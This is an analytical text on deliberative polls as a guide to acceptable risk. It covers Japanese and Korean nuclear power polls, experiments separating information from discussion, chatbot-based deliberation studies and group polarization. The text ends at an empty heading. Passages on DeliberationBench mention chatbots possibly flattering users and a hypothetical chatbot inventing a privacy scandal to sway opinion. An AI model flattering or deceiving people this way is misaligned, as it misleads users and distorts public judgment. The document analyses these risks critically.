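The governments of Japan, in August 2012, and South Korea, in October 2017, used national deliberative polls to help decide the future of nuclear power. The worst nuclear accidents are rare but very large, and they harm people who may have had no say in using the technology. More Japanese participants wanted to give up nuclear power after deliberating than before, while more Korean participants wanted to finish two partly built reactors.

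### Japan: more support for ending nuclear power

The Japanese poll took place 17 months after an earthquake and tsunami destroyed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The government had promised to review energy policy from scratch, and it asked the public whether nuclear power should supply none, 15%, or 20–25% of Japan's electricity in 2030. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White, 2015) describes a hurried six-week debate that summer, with public hearings, written comments and the deliberative poll. Nearly 90% of the 89,124 written comments favoured a phase-out, but the people who sent them had chosen to take part, and an anti-nuclear network had encouraged many of them. Only the deliberative poll, of the three, started from a random sample.

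A team led by Yasunori Sone, a political scientist at Keio University, surveyed 6,849 voters by telephone, and 285 of them came to Tokyo for the weekend. According to Schoff (2022), in *Energy Solutions*, these participants received a briefing beforehand on the three options, the history of Japan's energy policy and the pros and cons of nuclear power. Participants rated each option from 0 to 10, and the organisers counted them as supporters of their highest-rated option if they gave it at least 6.

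The Asahi Shimbun's *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions* reports that, on that measure, support for the zero option rose from 32.6% in the telephone survey to 41.1% on arrival and 46.7% at the end. Support for the 15% option fell from 16.8% to 15.4%, and support for 20–25% stayed at 13%.

More than half of the rise in support for the zero option came before the participants had met. The briefing may have caused it, but the option's average rating was the same on arrival as in the telephone survey (6.9), and reached 7.31 only after the weekend. So the early gain probably came from people rating the other options lower, or from the switch from telephone interviews to a paper questionnaire. Protests may have contributed too. By the organisers' estimates, which White cites, weekly demonstrations outside the prime minister's office drew around 100,000 people until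 mid-August. The poll, as described in the executive committee's summary report, *エネルギー・環境の選択肢に関する討論型世論調査 調査報告書【概要版】* (2012), had no control group, so nobody can tell how much opinion would have moved anyway.

Participants also rated how much weight they gave to four considerations in choosing energy sources.

| Consideration | Telephone survey | End of the weekend | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8.88 | 9.27 | +0.39 |
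| Stable supply | 7.66 | 8.05 | +0.39 |
| Preventing global warming | 7.10 | 6.80 | −0.30 |
| Cost | 6.13 | 6.18 | +0.05 |

The Asahi Shimbun linked the swing towards zero to concern for safety. But the weight on stable supply, which is usually an argument for nuclear power, rose by exactly as much. Concern about global warming, another argument for nuclear power, fell, which may also have helped the zero option.

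Public trust was very low. At the first hearings, some of the speakers in favour of the 20–25% option turned out to be nuclear industry employees. An official panel that reviewed the whole debate attributed the protests and written comments to mistrust of the government and anxiety about nuclear plants. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) reports that participants found no authority they considered reliable, even among nuclear specialists. Sone's explanation for the result was that many participants remained unconvinced that the plants were safe.

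The government acted on the debate, but only briefly. Its review panel concluded that at least half of citizens wanted a society that does not depend on nuclear power. Fewer than half of the participants in the deliberative poll had chosen the zero option, but many supporters of the 15% option also wanted a phase-out after 2030. In September 2012 ministers adopted a strategy that aimed to make zero nuclear power possible in the 2030s. A former official who helped draft it told White that the government would have chosen the 15% option without the debate and the demonstrations.

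Five days later, under pressure from industry, foreign governments and regions that hosted nuclear facilities, the cabinet agreed only to take the strategy "into account". The governing party lost the election that December. Its successor dropped the strategy and, in a plan adopted in 2014, called nuclear power an important source of base-load electricity. Exit polls in 2012 had shown that most voters still wanted a phase-out, but few had made it their deciding issue.

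### South Korea: more support for finishing two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after pledging to scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction near Ulsan. The project was 28.8% complete and had already cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). Facing an outcry, his government suspended the work and handed the decision to a deliberative poll. Moon promised to follow the result "no matter what" (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

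According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, an independent committee surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone. It then drew a sample of 500 from the thousands who were willing to take part. The sample matched the population in age and gender, and the survey respondents in opinion on the reactors. Of the 500, 471 completed the process.

They had a month to prepare, much longer than the Japanese had. They received a 70-page book in which each side wrote a chapter, and half of the copies printed the two chapters in reverse order. They could also watch eleven online lectures. At the three-day forum, each of four sessions began with presentations by the two sides, followed by an hour in groups of nine or ten. The two sides then took questions and rebutted each other's answers.

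Experts checked the numbers in the book but not the other arguments. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which wanted construction to resume, complained in a press release that the opposing side had corrected only 2 of the 19 passages the society had challenged and added notes to 5 more. The other 12 were left unchanged, and the society called them untrue. The panel still favored resuming construction, so any errors in those passages were not enough to turn it against the reactors.

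Choi's *Innovations in Managing Intractable Public Conflicts ― in South Korea* gives the results of each survey that asked about the reactors. His table puts support for stopping at 35.4% at the end of the forum, but his column of changes shows that this is a misprint for 39.4%. The last column below leaves out the undecided.

| Survey | Resume | Stop | Undecided | Resume, among those with a view |
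|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, August–September | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Start of the forum | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| End of the forum | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |
| End of the forum, forced choice | 59.5% | 40.5% | – | 59.5% |

Asked about the long run, 53.2% of the panel wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it at the same level and 9.7% wanted to expand it.

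Moon accepted both results. He let construction resume and said the government would build no further reactors. Environmental groups stressed the 53.2%, and a nuclear engineering professor read the vote to resume as a reason to reconsider the phase-out. Public support for nuclear power has since grown a lot. In January 2026, 61.9% of Koreans in an ordinary government survey supported the new plants planned at the time, as reported in Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*.

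### Undecided participants

The headline figures exaggerate the Korean shift relative to the Japanese one. Support for resuming construction rose by 23 points in Korea, while support for the zero option rose by 14 in Japan. But Korean support for stopping construction also rose, by 13 points, because over a third of the participants had started out undecided and everyone had to choose in the final survey.

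Among Koreans with a view, the share in favour of resuming rose from 57.0% to 59.5%, a change smaller than the 3.5-point margin of error Jung reports for the survey. During the three-day forum, the share didn't rise until participants were forced to choose. The undecided split in nearly the same proportions as everyone else. These results fit two statistical studies of the participants. Chung (2020), in *Public deliberation on the national nuclear energy policy in Korea*, found that most kept their initial opinions, though they became more sympathetic to the other side. *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* (2023) found that people who considered the process useful were more likely to change their answer, but not in any particular direction overall.

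The same calculation for Japan still shows a shift. The share of participants with no single favourite, presumably because they rated nothing above 5 or had a tie at the top, fell from 37.6% in the first survey to 24.9%. Among those with a favourite, the zero option's share rose from 52% to 62%. So deliberation, or something else that happened that summer, moved Japanese opinion against nuclear power by about ten points, while Korean opinion became firmer but hardly changed direction.

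The Japanese sample was also less reliable. Only 4% of the people surveyed by telephone attended. Matsui (2020) compares the two polls directly in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy* and judges the Japanese participants far less representative than the Korean ones. People who spend a weekend discussing nuclear power a year after a meltdown may well be more open to arguments against it than those who stay at home.

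### The options on offer

The Japanese were choosing a national target 18 years ahead, while the Koreans were deciding whether to finish two reactors. The Koreans were also asked about the long run, which is closer to the Japanese question, and their answers were closer too. More than five times as many Koreans wanted to cut nuclear power as wanted to expand it. Matsui finds that the Korean process strengthened support for a phase-out as well as for finishing the reactors. So on the long-run question, both countries moved towards caution.

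Some observers thought the Korean questionnaire had steered people towards a compromise. In The Dissolve's *nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, a reporter who supports the phase-out cites Ko Haksoo, a professor at Seoul National University. Ko objected that asking about both the reactors and nuclear power's long-term future invites "extremeness aversion", the habit of avoiding the options that look most extreme. The middle option would be to finish the reactors but cut nuclear power later. The reporter writes that most of the panel chose this combination, and Se Young Jang, a nuclear policy researcher, describes the result the same way in The Diplomat.

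The totals don't support that reading, because the 59.5% who wanted to resume construction and the 53.2% who wanted less nuclear power need not be the same people. If everyone who voted to stop construction also wanted less nuclear power, which seems likely, then only 12.7% of the panel, about 60 of 471 people, wanted both to resume construction and to reduce nuclear power. Most of those who voted to resume would then have been content with nuclear power at its current level or higher.

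Japan's questionnaire had a more obvious middle option, 15%. Anti-nuclear campaigners suspected the government of using the three options to steer people towards it, and the environment minister had said that 15% could serve as a base. Yet only about one participant in six supported it, both before and after deliberation.

### Money already spent

The Dissolve's reporter also blames the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of money that can't be recovered. He compares it to sitting through a bad film because you have paid for the ticket. He says the nuclear industry repeatedly made this argument and most of the media passed it on.

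But past spending can also be a good reason to finish a project, because it lowers the cost of finishing. Suppose a reactor will produce electricity worth $12 billion and costs $10 billion to build. Before work starts, the net benefit is $2 billion. Once the builders have spent $3 billion, finishing costs only $7 billion more, so the net benefit of carrying on is $5 billion. In the simple model from the motorcycle example, the acceptable risk level is now two and a half times as high, even though nobody has changed their mind about how bad an accident would be. The lower cost of finishing already accounts for the $3 billion, so the fallacy is to count it again as a waste to avoid.

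A participant could therefore consistently vote to finish these two reactors and vote against building a third. In *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, Isozaki (2018) argues that something like this happened, with undecided participants looking for a practical solution and concluding that the country could not switch to renewable energy immediately. The arithmetic above suggests that this describes a minority of those who voted to resume, but it may be accurate for many who had been undecided.

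Concern about wasted spending probably explains resuming's initial lead better than it explains any change in opinion. The dispute over that spending was already public before the telephone survey, in which resuming led by nine points.

The Japanese poll did not involve a comparable project. In August 2012 only two of the country's 50 reactors were running, so the participants were already living almost without nuclear power. Choosing zero nuclear power meant making that temporary situation permanent, while the Koreans who voted to stop were voting to abandon a project.

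### Fukushima and distrust

Fukushima must account for some of the Japanese participants' caution. But they had lived with the disaster for well over a year by the time of the telephone survey, so it explains why caution was high at the start more easily than why it rose over the next few weeks, unless the briefing and discussions led people to give the accident more weight.

Koreans also had reasons to be afraid. In 2016 the strongest earthquake ever recorded in the country struck less than 50 kilometres from the Shin-Kori site. Jang notes that almost 4 million people live within 30 kilometres of it, compared with 160,000 around Fukushima. The industry had covered up a power failure at one plant and falsified safety documents for parts. Jang traces much of the conflict to growing distrust of nuclear experts. Distrust alone therefore doesn't lead a panel to reject nuclear power.

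How the polls handled distrust may have affected their results. In Korea the rival camps wrote the briefing chapters and answered each other in front of the participants, and the president had committed himself to the outcome. Matsui found no stakeholder involvement in the Japanese poll and much less commitment from the government. Participants who don't trust any single expert can still learn from watching two of them look for mistakes in each other's arguments. But with only two polls, which differed in many other ways, nobody can isolate this effect.

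### Changed beliefs or changed values

Participants in both countries rated safety as the most important consideration. Koreans gave it an average of 6.7 out of 7, ahead of stable supply at 6.33 and the environment at 6.29. Yet one panel moved towards ending nuclear power, and the other voted to build two more reactors. A high safety rating is therefore weak evidence of how much risk a person will accept. Ana and Carla, who disagreed about the motorcycle, could both have given safety the highest rating.

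The Korean ratings also stayed nearly constant. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) compared the surveys at the start and end of the forum. The three researchers work at a graduate school for the nuclear industry. Of six considerations, only the effect on regional and national industry changed significantly in importance. Over the same three days, the number of undecided participants fell from about 130 to about 13. Those who put more weight on supply and cost tended to favour resuming, while those who put more weight on safety and the environment tended to favour stopping. It looks as though people arrived with their values largely settled and used the forum to work out which option fit them. Chung's finding that participants judged by their values, especially their political ideology, is consistent with this.

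Beliefs may have changed too. Lim Chae-young of the Korean Nuclear Society told Jung that accurate information had eased participants' worries, which would mean their risk estimates fell, though he had an interest in saying so. Sone's explanation for Japan is also about beliefs, since he thought participants still doubted that the plants were safe. The published figures discussed here don't show what probability of an accident participants expected or would have accepted, which leaves the same ambiguity as in the Norwegian poll on AI in public services.

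### Nuclear waste in Gyeongju

A smaller Korean deliberation in 2020 moved participants much further towards acceptance. The Wolseong nuclear plant in Gyeongju was running out of room for spent fuel, and three of its reactors faced closure in 2022 unless it could build more temporary storage. The journalist Moon Chaeseok reports in *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown* that approval of the new storage rose from 58.6% to 80% and then 81.4% over three surveys.

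The format borrowed from deliberative polling, but the sample was local. According to Asia Economy's *Review Committee*, the organisers picked 145 residents of Gyeongju from a random pool of 3,000 and gave them three weeks of study before a final discussion. In the end 118 were in favour, 16 against and 11 undecided. The final figures don't show how many of the new supporters had started out undecided and how many opposed. *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes*, which also covers this case, found that deliberation moved participants towards approval, unlike in the reactor poll.

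Asia Economy's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* reports that anti-nuclear groups called the process hasty and invalid because it left out residents of neighbouring Ulsan. Gyeongju was also an unusually willing community. In 2005 it had competed with three other places to host a site for lower-level radioactive waste, and 89.5% of its voters said yes. Choi compares this with Buan county two years earlier, where the government offered roughly the same money, about 300 billion won, but set off violent protests. Buan's governor had applied on his own, while in Gyeongju the local council had to agree and residents had the final vote.

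Choi attributes Gyeongju's acceptance of the waste site to the change of procedure. His timeline suggests another cause, because in December 2004 an official committee separated the site from a storage facility originally in the same package. Gyeongju's residents were therefore probably voting on a smaller hazard than the one Buan had rejected. There was also no deliberative event with briefings and moderated groups in 2005, so the vote can't show how deliberation affects acceptance. It does show that people may accept a hazard more readily when they can refuse it.

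### No general tendency towards caution or tolerance

In all three deliberations, the option that led at the start gained the most support: ending nuclear power in Japan, finishing the reactors in Korea and building the storage in Gyeongju. This pattern will appear if undecided participants split in the same proportions as those who had already decided, and such a split accounts for nearly all of it in the Korean reactor poll. In Japan, the leading option gained more than this would explain. Group polarization could be responsible, but so could arguments that had persuaded the early supporters and then persuaded others.

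Three cases from one industry in two neighbouring countries can't rule out a weak tendency in either direction, but they make it hard to argue that learning about a dangerous technology always leaves the public less worried or always more worried. Each panel's starting opinion and the exact question it was asked better predicted its final opinion.

How much AI risk a panel accepts could depend heavily on when it is asked. One panel might consider whether a company should begin training a powerful model, and another whether the company should release a model it has already spent billions of dollars on. As with the half-finished reactor, the second panel could reasonably accept a higher risk than the first, and the sunk cost fallacy might lead it to accept even more.

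## How much of the change comes from information and how much from discussion?

Between the two surveys of a deliberative poll, a participant reads a briefing, talks about the issue at home, listens to experts, thinks it over and argues with a small group of strangers. Any of these could change her mind, and so could answering the first survey. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues call all this "one, grand, undifferentiated treatment", because researchers usually compare only the first and last surveys.

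Suppose average support for licensing AI developers rises from 5 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The briefing could have produced the whole increase, the discussions could have produced it, or the briefing could have raised support by two points before the discussions lowered it by one. The before-and-after averages are identical in all three cases. Subtracting a control group's change doesn't separate the two effects, because the control group usually gets neither the briefing nor the discussions. To separate them, researchers have to give some people the information without the discussion, or survey everyone partway through.

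If most of the opinion change comes from reading, a regulator setting a risk limit could send a balanced briefing to 10,000 people and skip the expensive weekend meeting. If most of it comes from discussion, the limit will depend more on who happened to be in each group and how the groups behaved.

### Being surveyed twice

Answering a survey can change how people answer it the next time, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. *Beyond Polarization* measures this effect in the control groups from two of Meta's forums, the 2022 forum on bullying and safety in virtual worlds and the 2023 forum on chatbots. In the 2022 forum, 6,342 people from 32 countries deliberated, and another 6,101 only answered the surveys.

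The control groups' answers moved closer together on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 43 of 44 in 2023. Outside events may have contributed, but they are unlikely to have produced more agreement on nearly every question.

In 2022 the median fall in variance, a measure of how spread out the answers are, was 6.8% in the control group, which answered twice without deliberating, and 4.0% among participants. So the people who deliberated converged less than those who didn't. In 2023 the fall was 5.8% in the control group and 9.3% among participants.

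### Who changes places with whom

Averages and variances don't show which people changed their opinions. In this example, four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, and their ratings change in one of two ways.

| Participant | Before | After, version 1 | After, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Eva | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Finn | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Grace | 9 | 7 | 4 |

In both versions, the average stays at 5 and the final ratings are 3, 4, 6 and 7. In version 1, everyone moves halfway to the average, which people could do without considering any arguments. In version 2, the strongest opponent becomes a supporter and the strongest supporter becomes mildly opposed.

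*Beyond Polarization* calls this reshuffling "opinion mixing" and measures it with a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau). Researchers take every possible pair of people and check whether the same person gives the higher rating both times:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs.

A lower τ means more mixing. Four people make six pairs. In version 1, all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In version 2, three keep their order and three reverse, so τ is 0.

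Participants reshuffled more than the control group on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, but the difference was small. In 2022 the median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, which means that about 38 in every 100 pairs changed order among participants and 35 in the control group. In 2023 the figures were about 34 and 31. The researchers broke ties at random, so some of these pairs were tied to begin with. Most of the reshuffling therefore happened without deliberation, presumably because people don't give exactly the same answer twice on an eleven-point scale.

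The extra mixing may reflect genuine reconsideration, as the researchers think, but careless answers would also lower τ, and participants may have been tired after several online sessions. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because the control groups received no briefing and reading alone could have caused the additional mixing. The measure leaves out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey, and these people accounted for much of the movement in Meta's later poll on AI glasses.

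### The New Haven experiment

Farrar and colleagues found a way to measure the effect of the formal sessions without denying anyone the full event. In March 2002 they ran a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, on whether to expand the regional airport and whether towns should share the property taxes they collect from new businesses. Of 1,032 people interviewed by telephone, 133 came for the weekend. All of them had received a briefing on both issues.

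The researchers divided the participants at random into sixteen small groups. On Saturday morning, eight groups discussed the airport and questioned a panel of experts, while the other eight did the same for tax sharing. Everyone then answered the survey on both issues before switching topics. At that point the two halves had been given the same briefing and the same weeks to think and talk at home. They differed only in which issue they had just deliberated on.

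The table shows movement from local control of taxes towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, on an index that runs from −1 to 1.

| Participants | First interview to midday Saturday | Midday Saturday to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed tax sharing first (68 people) | +0.313 | +0.090 |
| Discussed the airport first (64 people) | −0.012 | +0.318 |

People's views on tax sharing hardly changed until they had a session on it, and then changed by almost the same amount in both halves. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, attributes most of the change to the deliberations rather than to the briefing or casual conversation.

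But each session included both an expert panel and a small-group discussion, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The session may also have worked mainly by delivering information. In each survey, participants answered two factual questions about tax sharing. The share of correct answers rose from 24% to 64% by midday on Saturday among those who discussed tax sharing first, and from 27% to 34% among those who had only had the briefing and the weeks at home. The second group had learned little about this issue from the briefing, so its unchanged opinions don't show what careful reading would have done.

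The airport results were different. Opinion moved away from expansion and towards closing the commercial service, by 0.168 among people who had discussed the airport and 0.085 among those who had not. That difference could easily be due to chance, and neither group's opinions changed noticeably afterwards. Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of the change on the airport came before the weekend. More than half of the change in Japan's nuclear poll also came beforehand.

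They suspect that the airport discussion had less effect because people already knew the arguments. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and mentioned tax sharing seven times. Two issues can't establish a rule, but if this is right, discussion could greatly change people's opinions about a numerical limit on AI risk. People hear about AI constantly, but few have had reason to ask what probability of a disaster they would accept.

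### What reading does without discussion

Two medical trials included a group that received information but did not deliberate. In *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015) asked whether patients and doctors should be free to choose any treatment regardless of the evidence for it. They compared 377 people who only received reading materials with 961 who received the same materials and then deliberated in one of four formats. The formats ranged from one two-hour meeting to a three-day panel with seven experts, and included an online deliberative poll.

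Deliberation increased knowledge and shifted attitudes more than reading did. Each format also produced a significant change on at least one measure. The two-hour format is the most informative because it had no experts, so its effect can't have come from them. However, its participants went over educational materials again during the meeting, and one significant result among several measures is an easy standard to meet. The researchers also placed some late recruits directly in the reading group, which slightly weakened the randomisation.

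The other trial is more relevant to acceptable risk. *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2013) asked 503 people aged 50 or over in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan, whether they would want to take part in medical research if they developed dementia. The four hypothetical studies involved a spinal tap, a new drug, a vaccine and an early trial of gene transfer by brain surgery. Before the trial, 92% were willing to join the drug study, but only 48% were willing to join the gene-transfer study.

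The researchers assigned 212 people to a day of expert talks and small-group discussion, 141 to receive the experts' slides by post, and 150 to answer surveys only. On a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", assignment to the deliberation day raised willingness by 0.21 to 0.30 points compared with the control group, depending on the study. The slides had no detectable effect in any of the four cases. For gene transfer, the estimates for the deliberation day (0.21) and the slides (0.17) were too close to tell apart at first, but a month later they were 0.27 and 0.01.

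Here deliberation made people more willing to take a risk themselves to help medical research, so the result is weak evidence about how people would judge risks that a company imposes on strangers. It also doesn't show whether participants changed their estimate of the risk or their attitude toward it.

The comparison with reading is weak too. Kim and colleagues sent the slides in the same envelope as the second survey, so some people may have answered without looking at them. The deliberation group spent a full day on the subject and could question the experts in person. The trial shows that mailing people slides is a poor substitute for that day, but it doesn't show which part of the day caused the difference.

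### Thinking alone

Some theorists distinguish reflection from reading and think reflection is what matters. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that conversation is valuable because it prompts people to weigh reasons in their own heads. If so, a good set of questions might prompt the same reflection without a group. Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore reply that people are naturally better at arguing for their own side, so they need opponents to raise reasons they would otherwise miss.

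Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023), put the two positions to a test. In 2017 they recruited constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform, and they analysed 402 of them:

- 198 people discussed it by text in 39 moderated online groups of two to nine.
- 102 people worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in a survey that made it hard to rush.
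- 102 people had access to the same information but could skip it.

The researchers then asked 41 questions about possible benefits, including satisfaction, knowledge, emotions and trust in government. Guided reflection raised scores by an average of 3.3 percentage points and group discussion by 5.8, compared with the group that could skip the material.

Compared with reflection alone, discussion mainly improved how people felt about the experience. It raised satisfaction with the session by 10 points, against 4 for reflection alone, and enthusiasm about the issue by 9 points, against 3. People who had talked in a group were also more likely to say they had changed their minds. But their knowledge rose by only 4 points, against 7 without discussion, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

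None of the 41 questions measured whether opinion on immigration moved towards or away from a particular policy, so the 5.8 points are not a shift in the sense used for deliberative polls. People can also believe that they have changed their minds more than they have. The group sessions lasted 45 minutes to an hour, while the solitary version took 10 to 20 minutes, so some of the apparent benefit of talking may come from spending longer on the subject. People assigned to groups also had to turn up at a set time, so those who took part differed somewhat from those in the solitary version, and Minozzi and colleagues weighted the results to correct for this.

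### What people say in the groups

If discussion changes opinions, what people say should help predict how their opinions shift. *Beyond Polarization* looks for this link in Shaping Our Future, a 2021 deliberative poll with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. The 617 participants met in 116 small groups to discuss eight proposals, including a wealth tax and electing the president by popular vote.

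The researchers used language models to classify 6,232 statements by whether each one supported the proposal, justified its position and added anything new. These judgments are subjective. When four people classified a sample of 40 statements as supportive, neutral or opposed, all four agreed on only 15. The language model predicted the other people's classifications at least as well as an individual person did.

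Support expressed in a group was the strongest predictor of how the group's opinion changed. On a scale of 0 to 10, a group whose statements averaged halfway between neutral and supportive moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal than a group whose statements averaged neutral. The link was about 30% stronger in groups that scored one point above average for justification on a five-point scale. New points made no detectable difference to how opinion changed.

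This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. People the briefing had already persuaded would speak in favour of a proposal and record a shift towards it, even if nobody in the group influenced anyone else. The poll also had no control group.

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only people who hadn't spoken on the proposal in question, on average 28% of a group. The link was still about three-quarters as strong. This makes it more plausible that listening changed minds, because silent people can't have contributed to the support they heard. But people may also stay silent because somebody else has already said what they now think.

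The definition of justification also matters, because the language model scored whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A true story about one chatbot that gave dangerous advice would score well, but the group could learn almost nothing from it about how often chatbots give such advice. If stories like this persuade people, a group could become much more or much less worried about a risk without estimating its probability any better.

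### Replacing the group with a chatbot

A conversation with a chatbot can supply information and arguments without other participants. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether such conversations move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll. The study recruited 4,088 Americans through an online research platform and used 65 proposals from four earlier American polls. Thirty-six of the proposals came from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, and the rest came from polls on taxes, benefits, energy and voting.

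Each person rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six language models, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss the topic, and the others talked about travel. The models, all from 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Conversations about the topic lasted ten minutes on average.

Support for the proposals tended to shift in the same direction after the chats as it had in the earlier polls. The correlation was statistically significant both for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and for the others (p = 0.02). It didn't appear among the people who had talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so a real correlation would have been harder to detect.

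These results suggest that at least part of a deliberative shift doesn't require a group. If people move in the same direction after ten minutes alone with a chatbot, the facts and arguments probably account for some of the movement. But the experiment can't show how much, because the chatbot also answers objections, asks questions and may flatter the user. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots and deliberative polls could move opinion in the same direction through different mechanisms. Another group that only read the same facts and arguments would have helped to separate the effect of information from that of dialogue.

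The standard deviation, another measure of disagreement, fell by 0.13 points in the earlier polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chats. The rise was not clearly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may give users the answers they want to hear, though they didn't test this.

The lack of opponents in the chats may also explain the contrast with the polls, but some of that contrast may have nothing to do with groups. In Meta's 2023 forum, the control group's answers also converged, by more than half as much as the participants' did. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is better evidence that other people matter. It narrowed by 0.31 points in the earlier polls but hardly changed after the chats (+0.03), and in Dallas the control group's views on the most divisive questions had barely changed. However, the polls also gave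 people expert panels and far more time, so the lack of a group may not fully explain the difference.

### Are deliberative shifts a standard of good influence?

Hewitt and colleagues want to use deliberative polls to judge whether chatbots influence people well. They argue that people who disagree about a policy can still agree that a process for discussing it is fair. Participants in a deliberative poll learn about the issue, hear from people who disagree with them and change their minds mainly for reasons they accept. If a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as the poll, that is some evidence that its influence is good too. They don't recommend training models to match the polls.

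The claim about reasons is the weakest part of the argument. The experiments above show that deliberation changes opinions, but none shows how much of the change comes from good reasons. Group pressure or a slanted briefing could also contribute, and a chatbot that reproduced those effects would still score well.

The standard is also imprecise on AI. Only four of the 36 net shifts among Americans in the 2023 forum were statistically significant. Many of the others may be noise, so we don't know whether deliberation moves American opinion on those questions, or in which direction. It therefore makes no sense to score a chatbot on whether it matches those shifts.

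Even a precise standard would miss some bad influence. Suppose a deliberative poll makes people more opposed to letting chatbots use old conversations without permission. A chatbot that invented a privacy scandal would probably push opinion the same way and pass the test. Another chatbot might tell users about a real improvement in privacy protection since the poll, make them less worried, and fail. Hewitt and colleagues recognise the second problem. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they warn that results on AI may go out of date especially quickly. They recommend investigating each large disagreement between a chatbot and a poll, but this would not catch the invented scandal, because the chatbot and the poll would have moved opinion in the same direction.

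## Does group pressure distort the result?

A participant may change her mind because someone made a good argument or because she doesn't want to be the odd one out. Psychologists have studied group influence for decades, and some of the best-known early experiments were about risk.

### From risky shifts to group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, gave people a series of written dilemmas. In one, an engineer could leave a secure job for a better-paid position at a new company that might fail. Participants stated the lowest chance of success at which they would advise him to move. They answered alone, then discussed the dilemma until their group agreed on a figure. The groups tended to accept lower odds than their members had chosen alone, and psychologists called this the risky shift.

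Later experiments also produced cautious shifts, usually on dilemmas where people had leaned towards caution from the start. Discussion seemed to push groups further in whichever direction they already leaned, so psychologists adopted a more general name, group polarization. The members of the group move in the same direction and often end up closer together, rather than splitting into hostile camps as the name might suggest.

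The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this finding into an objection to public deliberation. His paper *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) calls the effect a "striking empirical regularity". People who oppose the minimum wage, for example, are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to one another. "Groups go to extremes," he wrote more bluntly in his later book *Going to Extremes* (2009).

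*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group included people from only one city. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of the same group disagreed less after the discussion, and the gap between the two cities grew.

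*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same three researchers, reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike. If people had only been going along with the group in public, their anonymous answers should not have changed. Deliberative polls also rely on private questionnaires, so privacy alone may not protect their results from the same shift.

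If deliberative polls worked like the Colorado groups, their results would be a poor guide to acceptable risk. A panel that first wanted a limit of 1 in 10,000 might finish at 1 in a million only because most of its members arrived worried.

### Why like-minded groups drift

One explanation, which Sunstein discusses in *Deliberative Trouble*, is that each group has a limited "argument pool". Suppose six people discuss whether to delay a powerful AI model. Five lean towards delay, each for a different reason, and the sixth knows one argument against it. Once everyone has spoken, each supporter of delay has heard four new arguments for it and one against. Becoming more confident is a sensible response to that evidence, but the evidence was one-sided because most of the group already leaned towards delay.

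The other explanation is that people want approval. Someone who notices that her group favours caution may present herself as slightly more cautious than average, and if several members do this, the average moves towards caution. *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), a review of 80 studies by Caluwaerts and colleagues, describes a version of this in which people adopt a more extreme position to seem like model members of the group.

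Deliberative polls have some protection against one-sided discussion and pressure to conform. The briefing and expert panels add arguments that a group might lack, and random assignment mixes people who disagree. Participants don't have to reach a joint decision, and the organisers discourage votes and shows of hands, so nobody has to declare a final position in front of the others.

Random groups are only as mixed as the population they are drawn from. In the SARA survey, 80% of Australians supported a ten-year delay in advanced AI to make a catastrophe less likely. If organisers drew groups of ten at random from such a population, about two-thirds of the groups would have at least eight supporters of the delay, and one in nine would have only supporters. On a question like this, the briefing and the experts would have to supply most of the opposing arguments.

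### Measuring distortion in 21 deliberative polls

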